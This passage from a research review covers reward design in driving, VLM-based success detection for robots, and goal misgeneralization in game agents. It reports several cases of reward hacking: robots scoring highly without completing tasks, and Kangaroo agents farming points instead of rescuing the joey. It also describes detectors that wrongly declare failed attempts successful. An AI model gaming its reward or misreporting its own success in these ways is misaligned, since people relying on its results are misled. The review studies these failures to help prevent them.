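In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that designers still set collision penalties by hand. Many reward functions give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The reviewers called for a framework for validating reward functions.

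Some later values are still low. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. If these were the only terms and parking scored 0, p would be one third, so a car could crash twice for every arrival and still score as well as a parked one. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By the same calculation, a car could hit five pedestrians or cyclists for every three arrivals. Both rewards have other terms, such as progress, and methods of this kind may also limit risk outside the reward, so these calculations don't describe the complete systems.

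More importantly, some widely used driving scores multiply their penalties instead of adding them. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes two such scores, PDMS and EPDMS, which take a weighted average of qualities such as comfort and progress and multiply it by factors for rules such as avoiding collisions. If a crash sets the collision factor to zero, the whole score is zero, no matter how much progress the car made.

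A parked car keeps some points for comfort and lane keeping, so it rightly scores higher than a crash. But a crash scores zero, the lowest possible score, which limits how strict the boundary can be. Suppose a parked car scores 0.6 and a perfect drive scores 1. The indifference point is then 0.6, so driving has a higher expected score than parking as long as fewer than four drives in ten end in a crash and the rest are perfect. Matching human risk tolerance would require a crash score much further below the parking score, which this scale doesn't allow.

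Rule-based scores are now used for training as well as benchmarking. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving system with them, and sorts the system's candidate paths into three groups using two empirically chosen cut-offs.

### Comparing driving scores with human preferences

Knox and colleagues needed only the preference for parking over a guaranteed crash, which almost everybody shares. More recent studies have collected thousands of human judgments about less obvious cases.

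In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) applied EPDMS to the recorded driving of trained human operators. The drivers averaged 0.90 on the test recordings and lost most of their points for lane keeping and slow progress. A car fails the lane-keeping rule if it is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds. A person who steers around a stopped vehicle can fail this rule while driving sensibly. The rule uses a fixed threshold where people adjust theirs to the context, as they do with Labov's cups and bowls.

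The researchers then paired human drives with alternatives that differed in lane keeping or progress. On 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS gave the preferred drive the higher score only 41.4% of the time, worse than guessing. A VLM they trained on such pairs reached 76.0%. The researchers had looked for cases where the score and people would disagree, so the 41.4% figure is a poor guide to how accurate EPDMS is in ordinary driving. The preferences also came from the lead author alone.

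*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 862 pairs from the same collection after removing ambiguous ones, and EPDMS now agreed with the human choice 56.5% of the time. EPDMS got between 480 and 490 pairs right in both tests. If the 862 pairs are a subset of the original 1,166, EPDMS had got nearly all the removed pairs wrong, and its score improved only because they were removed.

Their own system, DriveJudge, reached 82.8% on these pairs. Its VLM selects which of seven rules apply based on the scene, and ordinary programs then calculate the scores for those rules. For example, it may leave out lane keeping when the car has to pass a construction site. Sun and colleagues also had people label short stretches of human driving as reasonable or not. DriveJudge distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for EPDMS (0.5 is chance). Sun and colleagues have not yet used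 DriveJudge as a reward to train a driving policy.

These studies show that people and fixed rules rank drives differently, but they don't measure how much crash risk people accept. Both drives in each DriveCritic pair had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, so a judge could match every human choice in these pairs and still accept far too many crashes.

### Measuring and setting risk tolerance

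Asking people about gambles would fill this gap. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with Knox among the authors, developed a score that can include them. The trajectory alignment coefficient compares a person's ranking of possible outcomes with the ranking that a reward function implies. Without ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. It runs from −1 to 1.

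Their driving example gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take this gamble but otherwise ranks the options as the reward does. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That looks like fairly good agreement, although the one difference is about the acceptable crash risk. To find a person's threshold, one would have to vary the odds of the gamble and look separately at the pairs that compare it with parking.

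The coefficient seems to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted rewards for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained with their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of human preferences.

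Other researchers have made risk tolerance adjustable. Sisask and colleagues (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars that get 0.25 points for each waypoint and lose C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. The weight C varies randomly between 0 and 1 and is given to the model as an input. At 10 metres per second, a collision loses as many points as eight waypoints earn if C is 1, but fewer than one waypoint earns if C is 0.1. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does the same with weights from 0 to 3. Sisask and colleagues randomized the weights to produce varied traffic, not to match people. A developer who wanted a human-like driver would still have to find the right value.

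*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still lists undesired risk tolerance among the problems of hand-written rewards, and proposes ranking the objectives instead of adding them up. *Ethics2vec* (2025) examines the agent's behaviour rather than its reward. For a simple simulated car that has four hours to travel 250 km, it calculates how much accident risk each way of driving accepts in exchange for a lower risk of being late. The same calculation could show whether a trained agent is more careful than its reward requires.

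*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses human risk preferences most directly. It sets a risk limit based on the user's preference and the traffic density, and the agent must obey this limit as a constraint separate from its reward. But a preference for caution has no natural unit, so the designers still decide how much risk to allow for a "cautious" user.

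## Success: when a robot's task counts as done

Driving rewards are defined with explicit numbers, but a reward for "put the toy on the towel" first requires a way to tell whether the toy is on the towel. Robotics researchers increasingly use a success detector for this, a model that judges from a recording whether an attempted task succeeded. Most recent detectors are vision-language models (VLMs). Their judgments can be used to train the policy, the separate learned program that controls the robot.

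Whether a robot has succeeded at a task often depends on a continuous quantity, such as how far a peg has gone into its hole, how far open a door is, or how high a toy hangs above a towel. To classify each attempt as a success or a failure, a detector needs a threshold on that quantity.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four uses of detectors. A detector can supply the reward in training, so the robot learns whatever behaviour the detector accepts. It can filter recordings of attempts, and later policies imitate the ones that passed. Researchers can rank policies by the share of attempts that a detector accepts. Finally, a working robot can use a detector to decide whether to retry a task or move on to the next stage of its plan, as *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes.

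People rarely check individual verdicts in any of these uses, so the detector's boundary becomes the working definition of success. Moving that boundary can change the results. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored four policies for simulated household robots with an evaluator that matched human judgments better than the simulator's own checks did. Under this evaluator, the success rates fell sharply and the ranking of the policies changed.

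### Thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts

FailBench, published in September 2026, collects 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Each attempt comes with the instruction, a recording and the source's own label. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the rest. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors: six general-purpose VLMs, two VLMs trained for robot work and five specialized failure detectors.

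They scored them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of successes recognized + share of failures recognized)

One source contributes 67 failures and 13 successes. A detector that always answered "failure" would be right on 84% of these attempts, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma 4 31B followed with 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. The specialized detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63. None of them beat the general model it was built from, although two came within 0.003.

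Detectors' scores depended more on the kind of evidence than on the kind of robot. Detectors did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether two things were touching. On contact-rich assembly, where a person steers a robot arm to fit parts into a board, no detector scored above 0.60 and the average was 0.52. Only 124 clips come from this source, so a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04 and is not far above chance.

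### When in doubt, success

To see how the errors arise, Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma, the strongest model that makes its reasoning available. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful point, but Gemma still answered "success". After a failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning included the question "Is there any reason to believe it failed?" and answered no. In another case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning never settled whether the toy was in the drawer or only at it, but Gemma still counted the attempt as a success.

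The model also classified a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple does not appear in any later frame, but the model's reasoning describes it as clearly visible in the bowl.

These examples come from an informal inspection of a small share of the errors, but the scores offer some support for the bias. Of 30 failed attempts, Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 40% as failures, GPT-4o 53% and Gemma 73%. Not every model shows this bias. RoboFAC-7B, a specialized detector, rejected all 30 failures in one source, but also 28 of the 30 successes.

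Longer reasoning doesn't seem to remove the bias. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one. But harder cases may lead to longer reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether more reasoning would help on a given case.

Cropping the picture helped somewhat. One model looked at four frames and the instruction, then drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. The detector saw only that region. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by nearly 11 points on a simulated source, but by only about two on assembly, from 0.57 to 0.59. Gemma reached 0.65 on assembly, still a poor score, when the researchers blacked out everything outside the rectangle.

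### Results for newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, so these scores understate what current models can do. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested several newer models alongside RoboJev, a detector fine-tuned from an open VLM. One test set has 268 attempts by a single type of low-cost arm, the SO-101. The other has 459 attempts from labs and robots that RoboJev's robot-specific training did not cover. The table gives balanced accuracy.

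| Model | One robot type | Other labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The VLM it was made from | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The last three models received only four images of each attempt, while RoboJev and its base model received at least ten. The three might do better with more images.

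The 268 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which is also a source for FailBench. There, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. The newer models' apparent large improvement may partly reflect which attempts were selected. Navasardyan and colleagues used only attempts by the most successful policy, while Chen's set includes attempts by seven policies. The weaker policies may fail in more obvious ways, which would make Chen's set easier.

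Lyu and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict as people on 86% of 6,500 simulated household attempts. Google's latest dedicated robotics model in this series, released in July 2026, still has trouble judging degrees of completion. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that it sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, which they say is higher than competing frontier models achieve. It was better at finding the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of about one second.

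### Misread scenes and different criteria

A detector that accepts a failed attempt may have made a perception error, or it may apply a looser criterion of "done" than people do. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier model in Google's robotics series. The model scored attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). It gave a 5 to a robot that had to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, although the gripper was apparently still holding the monkey above the towel at the end. It also gave a 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer, and a 2 to one that had succeeded.

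Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video. It wrote that the gripper had placed the toy on the cloth. It described the robot grasping the handle of the closed drawer and pulling, and its account of the successful attempt stopped before the drawer opened. All three descriptions suggest that the model misread the scene, but, as with the bath thermometer, it may not have based its scores on what it reported.

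The toy at the mouth of the drawer is a different kind of case. Gemma located the toy well enough to raise the question of whether it was in the drawer or only at its mouth, but the instruction didn't specify how far in it had to be. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the ambiguity in their examples partly to camera angles and partly to underspecified criteria like this one, but they did not count how often each occurred.

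People's criteria vary too. Under the rubric Lee and colleagues used to check their labels, failing to release an object can be a minor fault, which still earns 4 points out of 5. *RoboGrade* (2026), by contrast, counts a placement as a success only if the robot has let go and the object stays where it belongs. In one FailBench source, any abnormal frame makes the whole attempt a failure, so a detector that judged only the final state could lose points even when it judged that state correctly. Sometimes a person cannot decide. The one person who labelled 200 clips from public collections for Chen found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure.

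Simulators can isolate differences in criteria because their built-in checks use the exact positions of objects, which rules out perception errors in the checks. Lyu and colleagues found that these checks matched human judgments on only 69% of the 6,500 household attempts. One check accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser because the mug was close enough and the gripper had moved away. Another accepted an attempt to lower the heat under a kettle, although the robot had turned the knob up, because the knob was still within the low range.

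Lyu and colleagues also tested having a VLM set the criteria for success before judging an attempt. Without this step, a small VLM given only the instruction and images of the end of the attempt agreed with people 82.5% of the time. Such judges sometimes invent requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that was open from the start. In PROVE, the same VLM first writes the conditions for success, using the instruction, pictures of the starting scene and the object, and an AI-generated picture of the goal. It then checks the final images against these conditions without seeing the generated picture again.

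Agreement rose to 96.8%, and about four fifths of the mismatches disappeared, although the final images were no better. Most of the errors in this setting therefore seem to have come from poorly specified criteria. The criteria may account for a smaller share than this suggests, because the picture of the starting scene also helps the VLM find the right mug, and explicit conditions direct its attention to the right details.

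Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, directly varied how far a simulated robot lowered a cube towards a tray. The robot never let go of the cube, so every attempt was a failure. An open Qwen model, given the view from a low camera in front, accepted as successes none of 160 attempts with the cube above the tray's rim and 148 of 160 with it below. This sharp switch probably reflects what the camera can see, since the rim can hide the gap under the cube. But a lower cube is also closer to being placed, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

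They then asked five closed models separate questions about visual cues, including the grasp. Claude Opus 5.5 was much less likely to accept an attempt when it reported that the gripper still held the cube. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reporting a grasp made almost no difference to whether they accepted the attempt. A model that reports the grasp and still accepts the attempt has not missed the grasp. Its criterion may not require release, or it may fail to use what it has seen.

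The wording of an instruction can also change the verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same recordings with differently worded instructions that had the same meaning. Some of the rewordings described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. Across such rewordings, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory verdicts on 30% of the recordings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61%. The RoboReward models, which Lee and colleagues had trained to score robot attempts, did so on 9 to 11%. Because the recordings were the same, missing visual evidence cannot by itself explain the contradictions, though the wording may affect what a model looks for.

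Both kinds of error clearly occur, but nobody has sorted FailBench's errors by kind, so the share of each is unknown. On assembly tasks, misreading is the more likely problem, because the contact that determines success may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

### Why some published scores are much higher

Reported figures for success detection include FailBench's 0.77, RoboJev's 95.2% and the 0.965 that Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) report in *TOPReward*. They differ in what they measure and which recordings they cover, so the two higher figures do not by themselves show that success detection is nearly solved.

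TOPReward does not ask a VLM for a verdict. It shows the VLM a video with the statement that the robot completes the task, and compares the probabilities that the VLM assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word:

m = log P(True) − log P(False)

It calculates m for the video cut off at successive points and measures how much m rises from the first three points to the last three. Half of the score comes from this rise, and the other half comes from a similar comparison of "Yes" and "No" for the whole video.

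The 0.965 is a ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It measures only the ranking, so a high AUC shows that a good threshold may exist, but the detector may not use it. If a detector scored every success 0.4 and every failure 0.3, its AUC would be 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject everything, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. In Chen's tests, a trained reward model called Robometer-4B had a milder version of this problem, with an AUC of 0.82 on the 459 attempts but a balanced accuracy of only 60%.

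TOPReward's recordings also seem easier. The test used 279 attempts, 150 of them successful, all from one of the benchmark's four robot platforms. Robometer-4B had an AUC of 0.93 on these attempts, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on Chen's two sets. (The two studies may have used different outputs of the model.)

RoboJev's 95.2% is a balanced accuracy, the same measure FailBench uses. But part of RoboJev's training data came from the same benchmark and type of robot, though from different recording sessions. On the other labs and robots it scored 78.2%, close to the best result on FailBench and slightly below its base model's score.

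Some older scores are even less informative. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the test cases were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well.

The share of near-misses is harder to compare because the data sets have no common scale for them. Both FailBench and Chen's tests leave out doubtful cases. FailBench excludes attempts that its sources had graded as "suboptimal", partial progress or 4 out of 5, and Chen did not score the 65 unclear clips. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases that would reveal a threshold shift, as happened in the tests of "near" that skipped distances around the cut-off. FailBench's score of 0.77 therefore applies to comparatively clear outcomes.

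Near-misses can also make up a larger share of failures as a robot improves. In 20 runs of the tray task, Guan and colleagues trained a policy only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Attempts that ended with the cube still in the gripper fell from 15.9% to 1.8% of the total, but a larger share of them were below the rim. The unchanged detector accepted 50% of all attempts that ended with the cube in the gripper, up from 31%. Accepted failures still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, but a test of the detector before training would have overestimated the share of later failures it could catch.

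### Detectors as rewards for a real robot

Lee and colleagues used two detectors, their own RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded, and at the end of each attempt it received a score from one of the detectors or from a person. The table gives the success rates in 20 trials after training.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
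|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With only 20 trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be partly chance, especially for the drawer. The gap between the person and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is too large to be explained by chance. On the towel task, the Gemini model's reward achieved almost nothing. One reason may be that the model accepted a toy monkey held in mid-air over the towel, so the robot could get the full reward without letting go. Lee and colleagues do not report how often this happened in training.

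The two detectors had differed less on a benchmark of 2,831 attempts, where their scores on a scale from 1 to 5 were off by an average of 0.67 points for RoboReward 8B and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate rewards led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83). But RoboReward 8B later scored only 0.62 on FailBench, below GPT-4o, so a detector can be weak across many sources and still be useful for a particular task. Anyone who wants to use a detector as a reward should test it on recordings of that task, including attempts that nearly succeed.

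Other experiments with VLM rewards had worse results. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots trained on rewards from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 mostly failed by earning high scores without completing their tasks. They were optimizing for a reward that put the boundary between success and failure in the wrong place.

A reward can also avoid a single cut-off. Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller detector that reports the state of each condition, such as whether a door is closed, nearly closed or open. A closed door gets no penalty, a nearly closed one 0.3 and an open one 1. In simulated training, this graded reward raised success by 2.0 points over the same detector's yes-or-no outputs, and by 4.6 points over the simulator's own reward. The designers still chose the penalties. An object that is in the right place but still in the gripper gets a penalty of 0.8, which is much harsher than the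 4 out of 5 it can get under the RoboReward rubric.

### Attempts wrongly recorded as successes

Many training collections rely on something simpler than a VLM, such as an automatic check by the robot itself. If the check passes a failed attempt, a policy that learns by imitation will treat the failure as an example to copy. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (June 2026), Bedi examined such cases in simulation. A two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg. To produce failures, Bedi slightly shifted and turned the objects and varied their friction. The robot's check used only data from its own joints, and Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that passed.

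238 of the cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 of the peg insertions (31.8%) counted as successes had failed. In most of the failed transfers, the cube ended up in the wrong place, and in all the failed insertions, the peg was not properly seated. The rates depend on how strongly Bedi disturbed the objects and how lenient the check was, so they are not estimates for real data sets.

Bedi then trained simple classifiers to find the false successes. A classifier that used joint speeds found 97% of them for the cube but only 65% for the peg. One that used the object's position and size in the final image found 99% for the cube and 94% for the peg. The joint-speed results are probably too high, because they depend on differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real robot would hide.

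Bedi's classifier scored 94% on pegs, while scores on FailBench's assembly clips were near chance. The classifier's task was much easier because it had one known task, a clean simulated image and labelled examples of both outcomes. For a factory that repeats one insertion thousands of times, a small classifier like this may be better than a general VLM at detecting when the task is done, provided someone has first checked by hand which pegs were actually inserted.

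## Goals in games: what an agent pursues when the level changes

Success detectors and dashcam monitors only evaluate recordings, but in a simple video game, researchers can watch a trained agent act, then move its target and see whether the agent follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally for the first time.

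The agents were small networks that took the screen image as input and learned by trial and error from rewards. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

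A mouse in a maze did much the same. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to that corner.

An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will sometimes run into it anyway, so the failure rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may exist because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that collects more than half of the coins may therefore hardly be responding to them.

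### More varied training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and they missed it even less often as that percentage rose.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. They placed it at random between some point in the level and the level's right end. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins in the other 80%.

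Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the top right corner, varying the size of the region. The agents used location as a guide unless the region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later tested the same agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Those trained with a region one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese far from the corner. The agent trained with a region five squares wide reached the cheese in 71% of the test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Perhaps an agent that heads for the corner first only needs to learn to approach nearby cheese.

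Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Let α be the share of training levels in which going to the corner is the wrong thing to do. In the terms used for the bath water, these levels make up the disagreement region. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most one point on each of these levels and nothing on the others. Therefore

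best possible average score − average score of the corner agent ≤ α

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops once the agent is within 2% of the best score. If α is 1%, the corner agent is good enough, and training may produce it. This shows only that misgeneralization is possible, since which good-enough policy the agent learns depends on the network and the training method.

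The proposed remedy is to train on regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, these will be levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the agent trains on many of them however rare they were originally. In the cheese maze, agents given standard training misgeneralized when such levels were rare. Regret-based training still worked there when they made up 1% of the original levels, though it failed in some experiments.

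The method assumes that designers can create the unusual levels and that the reward is correct in them. These conditions are easy to meet when the goal is cheese, but for a word like "dangerous", the reward in an unusual case depends on where somebody chooses to draw the boundary.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In these experiments, a "goal" is whatever best explains what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues make this precise with Bayes' rule:

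P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the mouse walks past the cheese to the empty corner. If a corner-seeker would take that path with probability 0.9 and a cheese-seeker with probability 0.05, observing it multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking the corner rather than the cheese by 18. In the training mazes, both would be equally likely to take any given path, so no number of training runs would change the odds.

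Langosco and colleagues also calculate how probable it is that an agent is pursuing a goal rather than reacting to its surroundings by fixed rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only in the first case. They tested the calculation on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The probability of a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the target's old position and 0.07 for paths that were mostly random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

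Researchers tested whether the CoinRun agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to those values. This part had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

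This is a wrong dimension and not a threshold shift, because the CoinRun agent goes by position, which merely went along with the coin in training, as steam did with hot water. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before. (Langosco and colleagues' agent missed somewhat fewer coins than they calculated for an agent that cannot see them, so the coin may have had a small effect.)

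Such an agent needs to learn which feature is the goal. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for Aligned AI, used the company's proprietary algorithm for this. It analysed unrewarded footage from 50 new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. After a person chose the coin function, further training raised the share of coins collected from 59% to 72%.

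### A wrong goal despite a correct reward

The CoinRun agent received a reward only when it got the coin, as its designers intended. In reward misspecification, the reward itself is wrong, as with the driving rewards that ranked a crash above parking and the robot reward from a detector that accepted a toy held in mid-air.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a case from the Atari game Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. But punching monkeys earns more points, so trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that instead.

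The agent's score helps to tell the two problems apart. The Kangaroo agent scores well while doing the wrong thing, so the game's points reward the wrong behavior. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for getting closer to the joey. The coin reward in CoinRun needs no correction, because the agent scores badly on it when it does the wrong thing in the new levels.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together. Suppose a robot learns to put toys on a towel from a detector that also accepts toys held above the towel, and every towel in training is yellow. The robot might learn to hold toys above anything yellow. Fixing the detector would teach it to let go, but it might still put the toys on a yellow plate.

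### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found a wrong dimension in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They had built agents that are easier to inspect than ordinary networks. Each agent first turns the screen into named quantities, such as the ball's position or the distance between two objects, then uses a decision tree to choose its move from them. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because all the information has to pass through concepts that people can read.

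The tree for Pong mostly used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both their own concept-bottleneck agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. The ordinary networks had looked fine before this test because importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles. The researchers easily fixed the concept-bottleneck agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It could then play with the opponent visible or hidden.

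The hidden-opponent test does not show goal misgeneralization under a strict definition, because the agent lost the object it was following and played at random, which is not competent pursuit of any goal. The researchers also used a better test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so the agent can still follow the paddle to the wrong place.

### Shape, colour and the order of training

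In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it generalized by colour rather than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given shape and colour, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another target. Afterwards, they tested every agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pairing, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

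The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this, since these agents had only seen one object at a time.

Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects and networks, and some features attracted agents much more than others (crosses the most, black the least). Predicting an agent's choice from a general rule about colour and shape would therefore be risky.

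The goal from the first round of training also persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young point out that developers also train frontier AI systems in several stages, but their experiment doesn't show whether early goals persist in the same way in those systems.

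### Goals that differ by degree

Two small games by Shah and colleagues come closer to testing a category boundary, because the intended behaviour depends on a quantity. In the first, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more remain, so the best policy is to stop chopping when trees become scarce.

The researchers measured how readily the agent chopped at each number of remaining trees, in effect a response curve. Early in training, the agent still chopped when only one to three trees were left, and it wiped out the forest in most copies of the game. Later, it stopped chopping at those numbers. By the end, it held back with six or fewer trees and chopped readily with seven or more. The agent used the right dimension at each stage, but its threshold moved. This is the clearest threshold shift in these games, although the threshold is compared with the best policy,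 not human judgment.

In the other game, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and so got fewer apples. Its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training with episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

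Shah and colleagues also tested a language model, Gopher, which is now several generations old. Its prompt contained ten arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for each unknown value and then gives the answer. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly. With no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It seems to have learned the goal of asking at least one question, which fitted every example. Neither of the maze experiments from 2025 and 2026 included a language model.

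### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The maze agent trained with a region five squares wide sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues, in a project supervised by Alexander Turner, tried to predict where it would go. They looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate.

Three distances predicted the choice:

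- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of the three distances was greater. A logistic model using all three was right in 82.4% of the mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The agent behaved as intended most reliably when the cheese was near its position in training.

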